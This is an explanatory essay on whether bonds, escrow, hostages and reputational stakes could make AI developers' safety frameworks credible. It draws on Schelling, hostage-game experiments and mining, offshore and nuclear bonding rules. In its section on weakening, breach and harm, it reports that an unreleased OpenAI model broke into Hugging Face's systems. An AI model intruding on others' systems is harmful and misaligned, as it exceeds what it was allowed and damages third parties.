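# Bonds, Hostages and Reputational Stakes as Commitment Devices for AI Developers

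## What it means to back a safety promise with something that can be lost

People and companies sometimes back a promise by agreeing to lose something of value if they break their word. A mining company may pledge money against the cost of restoring the land it digs up. A saver may choose an account that charges a penalty for early withdrawal. Economists call this arrangement a commitment device, and the thing at risk is the stake. The idea dates from the 1950s, when the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by visibly limiting his own later choices, because the other side then has a reason to believe him.

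The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence make promises about testing their models and holding back the dangerous ones, but they can mostly rewrite those promises and lose little directly. Whether a stake could change that for firms worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more depends first on what the promises are and how they fail.

### Developers and their safety frameworks

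A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that California applies the term to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

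In a safety framework, a developer publishes which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of AI risks, also lists frameworks from other companies, including Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere.

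The main building block is the if-then commitment. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. In the primer's worked example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice out of it. It may store the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because a thief could use the weights to run the model and undo its refusals. A developer that cannot keep the weights this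 secure should neither deploy nor store the model.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High" capability, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they also set conditions for halting development and deployment when the mitigations fall short.

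For the first few years, the conditions that would trigger these promises had not been met, so the promises were easy to make. That changed in 2025, when, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

### Who can change the promise

A company that writes a voluntary framework can usually amend it. In the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and a "living document". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect and to logging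 the differences. Its log lists nine versions since September 2023. These rules make changes easy to see, but they don't require Anthropic to forfeit anything when it makes one.

OpenAI is in much the same position. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI presented the change as a tightening, but a company that can tighten a document on its own authority can generally loosen it the same way.

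Legislators have begun to make developers' safety frameworks legally binding, but developers can still change them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. Under the resulting *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. If the developer makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The statute does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. A developer that would break California law by ignoring its framework may therefore be able to edit the framework first and then do the same thing legally, provided that it gives its reasons.

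The fine is also small. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. The lower maximum is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a developer counts as "large".

ARI, a US advocacy group on AI policy, counts three states that have enacted statutes on safety frameworks. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) shows that Congress had not overridden state AI laws by late November 2026. However, a pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would limit new state requirements for developers on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

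### Why a sincere promise may not last

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it looks best in advance but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though the planner has learned nothing it could not have foreseen. Safety promises are vulnerable to this problem.

Suppose a developer promises in January not to release a model that fails a safety test. The promise is sensible at the time because it may reassure customers and regulators. It may also lead rivals to promise the same, an effect that Anthropic (2026) calls a "race to the top" and lists among its original hopes for its own policy. By November the model is ready but has failed the test, and a rival has just released something better. The developer has already had much of the benefit of promising, and keeping the promise would now mean losing sales and falling behind. The managers who want to drop the promise may have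 meant it in January.

Competition also gives a developer a respectable reason to drop a safety promise. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This may well be correct, but any developer can make the same argument when a rival pulls ahead, and it applies most strongly to the promises that are hardest to keep. The research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate mitigations in place in time. Anthropic gave up the unconditional form of that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

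Contracts a developer has already signed have the same effect. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed to a decade of spending on computing infrastructure, most of it non-cancellable. A developer with such commitments would still owe the payments during a pause, without revenue from the delayed model.

Outsiders can see all of this in January too, so they discount the promise. This hurts a developer that fully intends to keep its word, because its promise looks the same as one from a developer that doesn't. It can therefore benefit from limiting its own later choices.

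One reason for caution here is that a developer may change its mind because it has learned something. If a test turns out to measure nothing useful, the developer should replace it, and a promise that forbids this is a bad one. Another reason is that outsiders can find it very hard to tell a correction from a retreat, particularly when the company writes the explanation for both.

Developers do sometimes make real sacrifices for safety promises that no bond backs. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 18, 2026, OpenAI says that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This counts against the view that only a posted sum can restrain a developer. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI will do next time, because OpenAI sets those standards itself and can decide that a model meets them.

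### Weakening, breach and harm

A safety promise can go wrong in three ways, and a stake that guards against one may do nothing about the others. The developer can weaken the promise by changing its text to require less. It can breach the promise by failing to do what the current text requires. Or its model can cause harm, meaning injury or damage, whatever the text required.

A minor episode at Anthropic shows the difference between breaching a safety policy, weakening it and causing harm. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under its policy, and its policy page still carries the result (Anthropic, 2026). The policy had called for evaluations every three months, and the company finished the latest round three days late, which was a trivial breach. The new version weakened the policy by lengthening the interval to six months. The company judged that its lapses that year had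 posed minimal risk, so there was no significant harm.

If Anthropic had staked money on the policy, its losses would have depended on what triggered the forfeit. It would have lost money over the three-day breach if the stake covered breaches, but not if it covered only harm. A stake against weakening the policy would have penalised the move to a six-month testing interval, although Anthropic's explanation, that the shorter interval forced teams into rushed and lower-quality testing, is plausible.

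Deciding which of these has happened can take judgment. In the same review, Anthropic reported that it had replaced some placeholder tasks named in the policy with tests it considered stronger, and that one reading of an ambiguous passage would have required it to amend the policy as well. Whether this was a breach therefore depends on who interprets the passage. An update can also weaken one commitment while adding another. In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed the group of employees guaranteed access to its fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, but also committed to disclosing when it redacts the public version.

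Harm can occur even when a developer keeps its safety promise. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. That incident would not have broken a promise never to *release* a dangerous model. A developer can also break such a promise by releasing a model that failed its tests and, by luck, cause no harm.

The distinction also answers part of an objection to this approach. The opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that bonds, liability insurance and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody can pay for a catastrophic or existential harm. Its author wants licensing, independent testing and legal power to halt a project. This is a strong argument against a stake that falls due only when harm occurs. It is much weaker against a stake that falls due on breach, because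 that stake is meant to deter the release, and the developer loses the money on the day it releases the model, whether or not anyone has been harmed. However, if the developer releases the model anyway, collecting the money does not undo the release.

### What a developer could put at risk

The simplest stake is money, either cash that an independent party holds in escrow until the developer has met stated conditions, or a guarantee that a bank or insurer will pay if the developer defaults. A developer could instead pledge assets, such as shares or equipment, and lose ownership or control of them if it breaks its promise. Insurance cover can also serve as a stake where the developer needs it to do business, since an insurer can raise the price or withdraw the cover when the developer drops a safety practice. Reputation can be a stake without any formal agreement, because customers, employees,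 investors and officials may deal on worse terms with a company that has broken its word, or stop dealing with it.

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that fails a named independent test. It pledges a sum of money that it loses if it releases a failed model or deletes the promise. The pledge therefore covers breach and the crudest form of weakening. It does not cover harm, so if a model passes the test and later does damage, the developer loses nothing under the pledge, though a court may still hold it liable. The developer could also avoid the penalty by leaving the promise in place but swapping the test for an easier one, or by using a failed model only inside the company.

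As of late November 2026, no frontier developer appears to have publicly posted a bond, funded an escrow account or pledged any other forfeitable asset to back a safety commitment. Some may have done so privately, but an arrangement that outsiders can't see gives them no reason to believe the promise. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reported that the newest joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, is voluntary and carries no penalties.

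*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make a promise of restraint in AI development credible to other countries. One option, similar to a company posting a bond, is to place resources in escrow, since the sum could in principle be increased until the promise is believable. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear when the United States should get the resources back, and that a state with powerful AI might be able to steal them. The politically feasible amounts may also do little to change the country's choices, given the expected economic benefits of powerful AI. Theft seems unlikely for a company's bond, at least for now. Size is a more immediate problem, because the sum a board would willingly post may be far smaller than what the company stands to earn by releasing the model.

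## How a forfeit makes a promise believable

A stake works by changing what the promisor will want to do later. How large it has to be depends partly on who can see it and who can return it. Economists worked this out by studying far smaller bargains than the ones AI developers face.

### The house-buyer's bet

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a man who wants to buy a house for $16,000, though the seller knows it is worth $20,000 to him. Announcing that he will go no higher achieves nothing, because both know he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So he makes a bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000.

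At $16,000 the buyer is still $4,000 ahead. At $17,000 he would have been $3,000 ahead without the bet, but with it he is $2,000 behind. Paying even one dollar over $16,000 leaves him about $1,000 worse off than walking away. When he tells the seller that he won't pay $17,000, he is no longer bluffing, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept it.

The bet must be irrevocable, because a seller who thought the buyer could cancel it next week would wait a week. It must also be visible, because a seller who has never heard of the bet will hold out for $19,000 and the sale will collapse. Schelling therefore has the parties record and certify the bet. He admits that the example is artificial, since it assumes among other things that courts enforce bets.

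The buyer uses his bet to pressure the seller, whereas a safety promise is meant to reassure people. Schelling treats promises separately, saying people need them whenever an agreement leaves one party with a reason to cheat. His example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Few people would lend a company money or sign a contract with it if they couldn't sue it, though the right looks like a burden once a lawsuit arrives. In both cases the promisor gains now by making it costly to break its word later.

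### Buying a way out

Schelling also saw how the bet could fail. The third party collects only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which the buyer now won't do, so the bet is worth almost nothing to him. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 and leave him with nothing if he refuses. If he accepts, the buyer is no longer committed to the $16,000 limit, and the bargaining starts again.

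The $5,000 is what Schelling calls a transfer cost. It would move from one person to another, leaving the group no poorer, so the group can agree not to move it. A real cost uses something up. If the seller could reach the third party only by an expensive journey, the fare would be a real cost, and the bet would bind the buyer up to the amount of the fare. The effect would be similar if the buyer bet with many people, because the seller would have to bring all of them into the negotiation.

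A cash bond behind a safety promise can deter a developer by less than its face value, because the recipient may agree to waive it. Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by releasing a model that failed its tests, and has posted a $2 billion bond that will go to a named body if it does so. Releasing the model and paying the forfeit would leave the developer $1 billion worse off. But the body receives nothing if the developer keeps its promise, so the developer can offer it $400 million for a waiver. If the body accepts, the developer gains $600 million and the body gains $400 million, while the people the promise was supposed to protect are worse off and have no say. The developer is deterred only by the smaller of the forfeit and the price of a waiver, so the choice of recipient can matter as much as the amount.

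In a footnote on a related arrangement, Schelling imagines institutions that specialise in holding such claims and whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. An escrow agent with that reputation would make a safety bond much harder to undo.

A promisor can also pledge its reputation, which Schelling considered a powerful means of commitment and sometimes the only one. The pledge works only if others learn both what the promisor said and what it then did. AI developers meet the first requirement when they publish their frameworks. The second is harder to meet, because outsiders may never learn how a developer uses a model inside the company. Schelling's general advice in such cases is to tie the bargain to something people can observe, as when an employer pays a salesman for sales instead of effort.

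Excuses weaken the pledge further. Schelling notes that a negotiator who has to back down wants a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the other side will accept. A developer that publishes its reasons for changing a framework, as California now requires for material modifications, is well placed to offer one. The reasons may be good, but they still reduce the damage that the change does to the developer's reputation.

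### Hostages between trading partners

Schelling's buyer and seller have opposing interests in the price. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), which reworks a 1983 article, the economist Williamson looked instead at commitments that help two parties do business. He separates credible threats from credible commitments, although both usually rest on irreversible, specialised investments. A firm makes a credible threat to pre-empt a rival, for example by building so much capacity that a newcomer would face a price war. Partners make credible commitments, often reciprocally, to support an exchange. Williamson considers the commitments generally efficient and the pre-emptive investments commonly antisocial.

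A specialised investment loses much of its value outside a particular relationship. Suppose a supplier builds a plant that can make parts for only one customer. Once the plant is built, the customer can threaten to leave unless the supplier lowers the price, and the supplier has no other buyer. A supplier who foresees this may refuse to build, even though both sides would have profited. The customer can make the deal possible by handing over a hostage, which is something it loses if it leaves.

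*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009), a survey of research on the idea, gives a more familiar case. An employer wants to train a new employee but fears that he will take his new skills elsewhere. The employee can sign a contract to repay part of the training cost if he quits early, or he can buy a house near the job, so that quitting for a distant employer would mean moving again.

The two hostages expose the employee to different risks. The employer would gain from the repayment, so she may be tempted to mistreat him until he quits and then collect it. Williamson calls this the expropriation hazard. The house doesn't create this hazard, because the employer gains nothing when he has to sell it. A hostage that only the giver values is safer for the giver, but it doesn't compensate the holder for a loss. The house still makes the employee easier to mistreat, since the employer can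 break her own promises knowing that leaving would be expensive for him. If either side could cheat, both can post hostages.

For an AI developer, the expropriation hazard is that an adjudicator or recipient will find a breach because it wants the money. Cash is the worst hostage in this respect, because everyone values it. A stake that is useless to its holder removes that temptation but makes Schelling's problem worse, since a holder who doesn't want it will sell it back cheaply. The developer's bond would therefore need a holder that doesn't profit from a forfeit and can't waive one.

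### What a hostage has to do

Raub, partly in work with Jeroen Weesie, modeled the employer's problem as a game. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose both gain 0 if the employer doesn't train the employee. If she trains him and he stays, both gain 10. If she trains him and he quits, she loses 10 and he gains 15. She can see that he would quit, so she doesn't train him, and each misses out on a gain of 10.

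Suppose he first posts a hostage, something he loses if he quits after training. If it is worth 6 to him, quitting yields 9 and staying yields 10, so he stays. She can work this out, so she trains him. In general, posting, training and staying are all rational if the hostage is worth more to him than the extra he would gain by quitting, which is 5 in this example. These choices form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that neither player would do better by changing course at any point, even at points the game never reaches.

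Raub points out an odd implication of this simple version. An employee who is certain never to lose the hostage should be willing to post one of any size, yet real hostages are usually limited. Raub's fuller model, from 2004, deals with this by allowing the employee to lose the hostage without cheating, for instance by falling ill. In that model, posting the hostage also costs something, and the employer doesn't know whether the employee has any opportunity to leave.

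In this version, a hostage can still bind by making cheating unprofitable, but it can also compensate the other party or signal that the person posting it is reliable. Compensation becomes necessary when there is a high risk that things will go wrong through nobody's fault. Signalling works only if posting the hostage is easier for a reliable person than for an unreliable one. This limits its use for AI developers, because a rich, careless company may find it easier to tie up $1 billion than a small, careful one does. Outsiders would then learn more from a bond about the company's wealth than about its intentions.

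In *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, Raub and Keren (1993) used a game-theoretic model to predict when posting a hostage should lead to cooperation, then compared the predictions with people's choices in several experiments. The results supported both the subgame-perfect predictions and those based on maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. After reviewing these and later experiments, Raub concludes that compensation strongly affects trust and cooperation, so people seem to care about what they will receive if the promise fails as well as about the promisor's incentives.

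Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, tested whether evidence of one's own bad behaviour could serve as a hostage. They had 186 students in Bologna play a joint-venture game for money. If both players entered, the computer picked one of them to control the proceeds. Sharing gave each player €6.50, while taking everything gave the taker €8.50 and cost the other €1. After eight rounds, the experimenters gave the label "hawk" to the 94 students who had chosen to cheat at least three times. In some later rounds, hawks could reveal their label, which let a partner pay €0.50 to impose a €4 penalty on them. Students understood why they might expose themselves in this way and used it to cooperate. The penalty was twice the €2 gained by cheating, so it would have deterred a player interested only in money even if partners had imposed it just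 half the time.

Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2017) similarly found, in *Fostering cooperation through the enhancement of own vulnerability*, that subjects learned to cooperate only when they could make themselves more vulnerable to punishment. The experiments are good evidence that people understand hostages and respond to them, but weaker evidence about company bonds, because a company can hire lawyers to contest a forfeit, an option that students facing a €4 penalty in a laboratory don't have.

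### When the developer keeps its promise

A developer that cares only about its expected finances keeps its promise if

pF + R ≥ G

where G is the gain from breach, meaning what the developer expects to earn, or avoid losing, by breaking or weakening the promise. F is the sum it forfeits. The collection probability p is the chance that somebody detects the breach, the adjudicator rules it a breach and the developer actually pays. R is everything else the developer expects to lose, such as customers or staff who no longer trust it, after allowing for the chance that they stay. In Raub's simple game the hostage is always lost after cheating and there are no other losses, so p is 1, R is 0 and the condition reduces to F against G.

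Rearranging gives the smallest bond that works, F = (G − R)/p. If G exceeds R by $1 billion, the bond must be $2 billion when the developer has an even chance of having to pay, and $10 billion when the chance is one in ten. Better detection can therefore deter as much as a larger bond. A clause that lets the developer rewrite its promise freely brings p close to zero, however large the bond.

The condition must also hold when the developer is tempted to break its promise, and by then a rival's better model may have made G much larger than it was at signing. The developer would have to post enough to cover the largest G it expects, or add to the bond as G grows.

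Schelling suggests splitting a large agreement into a series of small ones, so that each side risks little at any point and both build a track record. A developer could stake part of its bond on each quarterly evaluation. That would suit routine duties but help less with a single decision to release a dangerous model, because the whole gain from breaking the promise may come at once.

### When it would post the bond

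The developer also has to be willing to post the bond, which requires

B > cF + wF

B is the benefit of being believed. c is the cost of holding each dollar of the bond over its term, including fees and whatever the money could have earned elsewhere. w is the chance that the developer loses the bond despite keeping its promise, so wF is the expected loss from wrongful forfeiture. In Raub's fuller model, too, the costs of posting must be small relative to the gain from being trusted, and the hostage can't be too valuable if its owner might lose it without breaking the promise.

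Suppose that c is 5% and w is 2%. The $2 billion bond then costs $140 million to hold. A board that intends to keep its promise and trusts the adjudicator may therefore be wrong to balk at the bond's face value. That trust may be hard to earn, because a stricter adjudicator will probably catch more breaches but also make more mistaken findings, raising both p and w.

### Who stands in for the trading partner

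In Williamson's setting, B comes from the supplier's refusal to build a plant without a hostage. A customer that won't give one doesn't get its parts. An AI developer's safety promise mainly protects the public, which has no comparable investment to withhold. The developer can train and release its models whether or not people believe its promise.

A developer that posts a bond gives up the option of breaking its promise later. Raub's employee gives up no such option, because without the hostage he would never have received the training that makes quitting worthwhile. Suppose the developer sees a 20% chance that breaking its promise would be worth $1 billion more to it than the reputation it would lose. Posting the bond then means giving up $200 million in expected gains, on top of the bond's $140 million cost, so B must exceed $340 million for posting to be worthwhile.

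The public is also poorly placed to police a developer's promise. Few people outside a developer can tell that it has skipped a test, whereas a supplier notices when its customer stops ordering. The public's one advantage is that it is hard to buy off, for the same reason that Schelling's buyer does better to bet with many people. But some smaller body would have to hold the bond on the public's behalf, and the developer could try to buy a waiver from that body.

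The missing benefit would have to come from someone who can withhold something the developer wants. A large customer might buy only from developers that post a bond, or an insurer might charge them lower premiums. Rival developers come closest to Williamson's partners, because each would find restraint easier if it could rely on the others, and they could exchange hostages. But their interests differ from the public's, and if they all came to regret a rule, they could release one another from it.

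A government could bar any developer from operating without a bond. B would then be the value of staying in business, which for a frontier developer should be far more than $340 million. But companies could lobby legislators for a smaller F, and the required bond could shrink before the bill became law, as the maximum fine in SB 53 did.

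## What mining, drilling, nuclear and construction bonds show

American governments already require some companies to post a bond before they can operate. A coal company can't get a mining permit until it has posted security for restoring the land, and comparable rules apply to offshore oil platforms, nuclear reactors and federal building contracts. These schemes have run for decades, so we can see what happens when an operator fails and a regulator tries to collect.

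### How a coal bond works

Congress passed the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act in 1977, after coal companies left large areas of mined land unrestored. An operator applying for a permit must submit a plan for regrading and replanting the site. The regulator, usually a state agency, estimates what it would cost the agency to do this work itself and sets the bond at that amount. It adjusts the bond when the mine grows or costs change. Inspectors check each mine about once a month and do a complete inspection every quarter.

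The operator gets its bond back in stages. The Act lets the regulator release 60% once the operator has refilled and regraded the land. The operator must then show that the new vegetation has lasted five years, or ten in dry areas. If the operator abandons the work, the regulator collects the bond and spends it on the site.

*Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that regulators held about $10.2 billion in coal bonds in 2017. Of this, $7.8 billion was in surety bonds, $1.2 billion was in collateral such as cash and bank letters of credit, and $1.2 billion was in self-bonds, in which the operator simply promises to pay.

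In principle, a bond of this kind is easy to size correctly. An operator that abandons a mine saves the cost of restoring it, so its gain from breach (G) is roughly the clean-up cost. A bond for the full clean-up cost cancels that gain if the regulator is certain to collect. The regulator can set the bond from an engineer's estimate of the clean-up cost, without knowing the operator's profits or plans.

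### Bonds smaller than the job

Operators forfeited more than 450 coal bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. According to GAO, the money covered the required work in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, while regulators had not yet determined the cost in the rest. The bond was therefore enough in about 70% of the cases where the cost was known.

That record is respectable, but it excludes bond pools, in which operators post less than the full cost and pay into a common fund. Kentucky and West Virginia, two of the three states with the most forfeitures, both have pools.

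West Virginia law has set mining bonds at $1,000 to $5,000 an acre since 2001. The West Virginia Legislative Auditor's *Special Reclamation Funds Report* (2021) estimated that these bonds cover 10% of the cost of reclamation. At that rate, an operator facing a $10 million clean-up would save $9 million by forfeiting its $1 million bond and walking away. Only the threat of other losses, such as losing its permits or being successfully sued by the state, would give it a reason to stay. A coal tax of 27.9 cents a ton supplements the bonds, but it raises less when companies mine less, which is also when more of them are likely to fail.

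The state also accepted smaller bonds from companies that had won awards for their reclamation work. Two of these companies later forfeited 41 permits. The auditor examined nine of those permits and found that the state had collected $952,880 and spent $4.5 million by August 2019. A similar discount for AI developers with good safety records would be risky, because a past record offers little protection if a developer's circumstances later change.

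Other estimates also put bonds well below the cost of reclamation. Appalachian Voices' *Repairing the Damage* (2021) covers seven eastern states, and West Virginia University's *West Virginia's Mine Land Reclamation System* (2024) counts the state's reclamation funds as well as the bonds. Mining Connection, a trade outlet, gives the figures for ERP Environmental Fund, a coal company that abandoned its West Virginia mines in 2020.

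| Sites | Security available | Cost of the work | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven eastern states (Appalachian Voices) | $3.8 billion | $7.5–9.8 billion | 39–51% |
| West Virginia, bonds and state funds (West Virginia University) | $1.1 billion | $2.3–3.6 billion | 31–48% |
| ERP's mines (Mining Connection) | About $125 million | Over $230 million | Under 55% |
| Nine forfeited permits (West Virginia Legislative Auditor) | $0.95 million | $4.5 million spent by 2019 | 21% |

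The two larger estimates count all the outstanding work at mines that still have permits. Solvent companies will do much of that work themselves, so the gap is not a forecast of what taxpayers will pay. Another reason for caution is that Appalachian Voices campaigns for full-cost bonds. The last two rows are better evidence of what a regulator finds when an operator has gone.

Some shortfalls come from the way regulators calculate the bond. They are not allowed to approve a mine they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the original bond includes nothing for treating it. If pollution appears late in the mine's life, the operator may no longer be able to pay for a bigger bond. An AI bond would have the same flaw if regulators set its size by assuming that the developer's safety tests had worked.

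Asking for a larger bond later works much better when the company is financially healthy. When federal officials found that they had left some costs out of a bond for a mine on Navajo land, the operator supplied the missing $5.7 million. Utah's regulator found a similar omission in 2014 and asked for about $195,000, but by then the operator had stopped mining and filed for bankruptcy, and it paid nothing.

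### Self-bonds and the coal bankruptcies

Operators like self-bonds because they tie up no money. Under the federal rules, an operator needs a history of solvency and must pass one of several financial tests, such as having an "A" credit rating or a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds may not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States. The Office of Surface Mining, which approved the rules in 1983, reasoned that some coal companies were financially sound enough to be unlikely to go bankrupt.

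These tests were hard to apply. GAO found that a state might not know how much an operator had self-bonded elsewhere, which made the 25% limit difficult to enforce. The accounts operators submitted described their past finances. A subsidiary could also qualify on its own accounts while its parent was in financial trouble, even though the parent might draw on the subsidiary's assets to pay its own debts.

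Three of the largest American coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, with about $2 billion in self-bonds between them. Demand for coal had fallen across the industry, so these promises lost their value at the same time. AI developers may face a similar risk, since a slump in demand for AI or in investors' confidence could weaken several of them at once.

In 2015 Wyoming's regulator found that Alpha Natural Resources no longer met the tests and told it to replace its $411 million promise with other security. Alpha went bankrupt without doing so. The regulator then let it keep mining with no valid bond, in return for a priority claim of $61 million if the company were liquidated, about 15% of the original promise. By then officials had no good options. They judged that Alpha was more likely to restore the land if it still had revenue from coal, and they may well have been right.

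Alpha replaced the Wyoming self-bond about 17 months after the order, as part of its bankruptcy settlement. Insurance Journal's *West Virginia, Alpha Natural Reach $300M Mine Cleanup Deal* (2016) describes another agreement, under which Alpha would keep its existing surety bonds in West Virginia, post $100 million in further bonds, provide $39 million in cash or letters of credit, and spend $109 million on clean-up over ten years. By October 2017, the Interior Department reported that all three bankrupt companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. If the companies had been liquidated instead of surviving bankruptcy, the states might have recovered little or nothing.

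Self-bonding has shrunk since then. McKim (2018) cites an estimate by the Western Organization of Resource Councils, an environmental group, that it fell 78% from 2015 to 2018. It is still legal. The Office of Surface Mining advised states in 2016 to stop accepting new self-bonds, then withdrew the advice. GAO recommended that Congress end the practice, but as of February 2026 Congress had not done so. McKim reports that a power company with a mine in Wyoming objected that reforms would raise its customers' rates.

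The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees mining on federal land, banned self-bonds for mines producing metals such as gold and copper in 2001, after bankruptcies in that industry. It argued that a company strong enough to qualify for a self-bond should have little trouble getting another kind of bond. The same argument would apply to an AI developer that offered its own high valuation as security.

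### A bond the regulator was afraid to call

ERP had taken on more than 100 mining permits, nearly all from the bankrupt company Patriot Coal. By March 2020 it had run out of cash, laid off all its workers and stopped operating. Patterson reported in *W.Va. Regulators Sue Coal Operator ERP, Here's Why It Matters* that the state's environmental regulator had issued 160 notices of violation and 118 orders over ERP's failure to correct problems. At one abandoned mine, someone had to keep pumping out water that could otherwise contaminate a river used for drinking water.

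ERP had clearly broken its obligations, but the regulator asked a court to appoint a receiver to take over the mines instead of revoking the permits and collecting the bonds. Revoking the permits would have passed more than 100 sites to the state's clean-up fund at once, which the regulator said would overwhelm the fund.

Indemnity National, the surety for ERP's bonds, backed about $620 million of the state's coal bonds, or 66.9% of the total. The West Virginia Legislative Auditor reports that the regulator also feared ERP's forfeiture would bankrupt Indemnity, which could in turn have left the state's funds insolvent. Indemnity agreed to give the receiver $1 million for the first 90 days.

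The receivership may have been the best choice available in March 2020, but it shows that a high chance of detecting a breach doesn't guarantee a high collection probability (p). The regulator must also be able to accept the consequences of collecting. The auditor recommended limits on how much a single surety could guarantee. Another precaution, at least for AI, would be to let the adjudicator collect only part of a bond for a smaller breach. Otherwise its only choices would be to do nothing or to risk the company's collapse.

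Even small claims can go mostly unpaid when the surety fails. GAO describes a surety in Alabama that became insolvent with $760,000 in bonds outstanding on four mines. By May 2017 the state had collected $127,000.

### Offshore platforms and the 2024 rule

Oil companies in US federal waters must eventually plug their wells and remove their platforms. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) requires general security from leaseholders and can demand "supplemental" security to cover more of the cost. Former owners of a lease may also remain liable for the whole clean-up if the current owner can't pay.

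BOEM tightened these requirements in April 2024. A leaseholder did not have to provide supplemental security if it had an investment-grade credit rating (BBB− or better) or if its proved reserves were worth at least three times the cost of decommissioning. Otherwise it had to provide enough security to meet the P70 estimate, the amount with a 70% chance of covering the full cost. BOEM expected the rule to bring in $6.9 billion in new security.

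BOEM then proposed to undo most of the rule before demanding any of the money. Its *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026), published in March, would lower the required credit rating to BB−, which is below investment grade. A leaseholder would also be exempt if a former owner of the lease met that standard. For everyone else, the required amount would fall to P50, a sum as likely as not to cover the full cost. The agency put the total relief to industry at about $6.2 billion. It took public comments until May 15.

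The proposal would also change the appeals process. Under the 2024 rule, a company that wants to suspend a demand while it appeals has to post a bond for the same amount. Without that condition, a company could post nothing until it lost its appeal, and its finances might deteriorate in the meantime.

A reasonable argument for the change is that taxpayers already have some protection if a wealthy former owner is liable for the clean-up, and a second layer of security takes money away from drilling. But the rules on offshore security have gone back and forth for nearly a decade, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). A company that expects the next administration to relax a rule has good reason to delay complying, and AI developers subject to a bond requirement could delay for the same reason.

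The offshore dispute also gives a rough idea of the cost of holding security. Offshore's *US Interior Department announces ‘rollback’ of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026) puts the industry's savings at about $484 million a year, or nearly 8% of the $6.2 billion in relief. If the savings are mostly the cost of security, this rate is higher than the 5% holding cost (c) assumed earlier for an AI developer. However, small businesses would have carried about $6 billion of the $6.9 billion, and they probably pay more for a guarantee than a large company does.

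Private parties don't always insist on security either. IPAA (2026), a trade association for independent oil producers, points out that large oil companies selling old leases could have accepted a lower price and required the buyer to provide security for the clean-up. In many cases they took the higher price, even though they could still be liable if the buyer failed. IPAA uses this to argue that the 2024 rule would give these sellers protection they had chosen not to buy. Large customers of AI developers might also prefer a discount to a bond, so relying on them to demand bonds is risky.

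### Nuclear trust funds

A nuclear plant stops earning money just as its owner has to begin dismantling it, so American owners set money aside while the plant is running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1988 decommissioning rules set a minimum sum by formula. For the largest reactors it was $105 million or $135 million in 1986 dollars, depending on the design, and owners adjust it for the rising cost of labor, energy and waste burial.

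Owners can use guarantees or pay the whole sum in advance, but they usually use a trust fund outside their administrative control. They report on the fund at least every two years and can't freely spend it on other things, so it is much safer than a self-bond if the owner gets into financial trouble.

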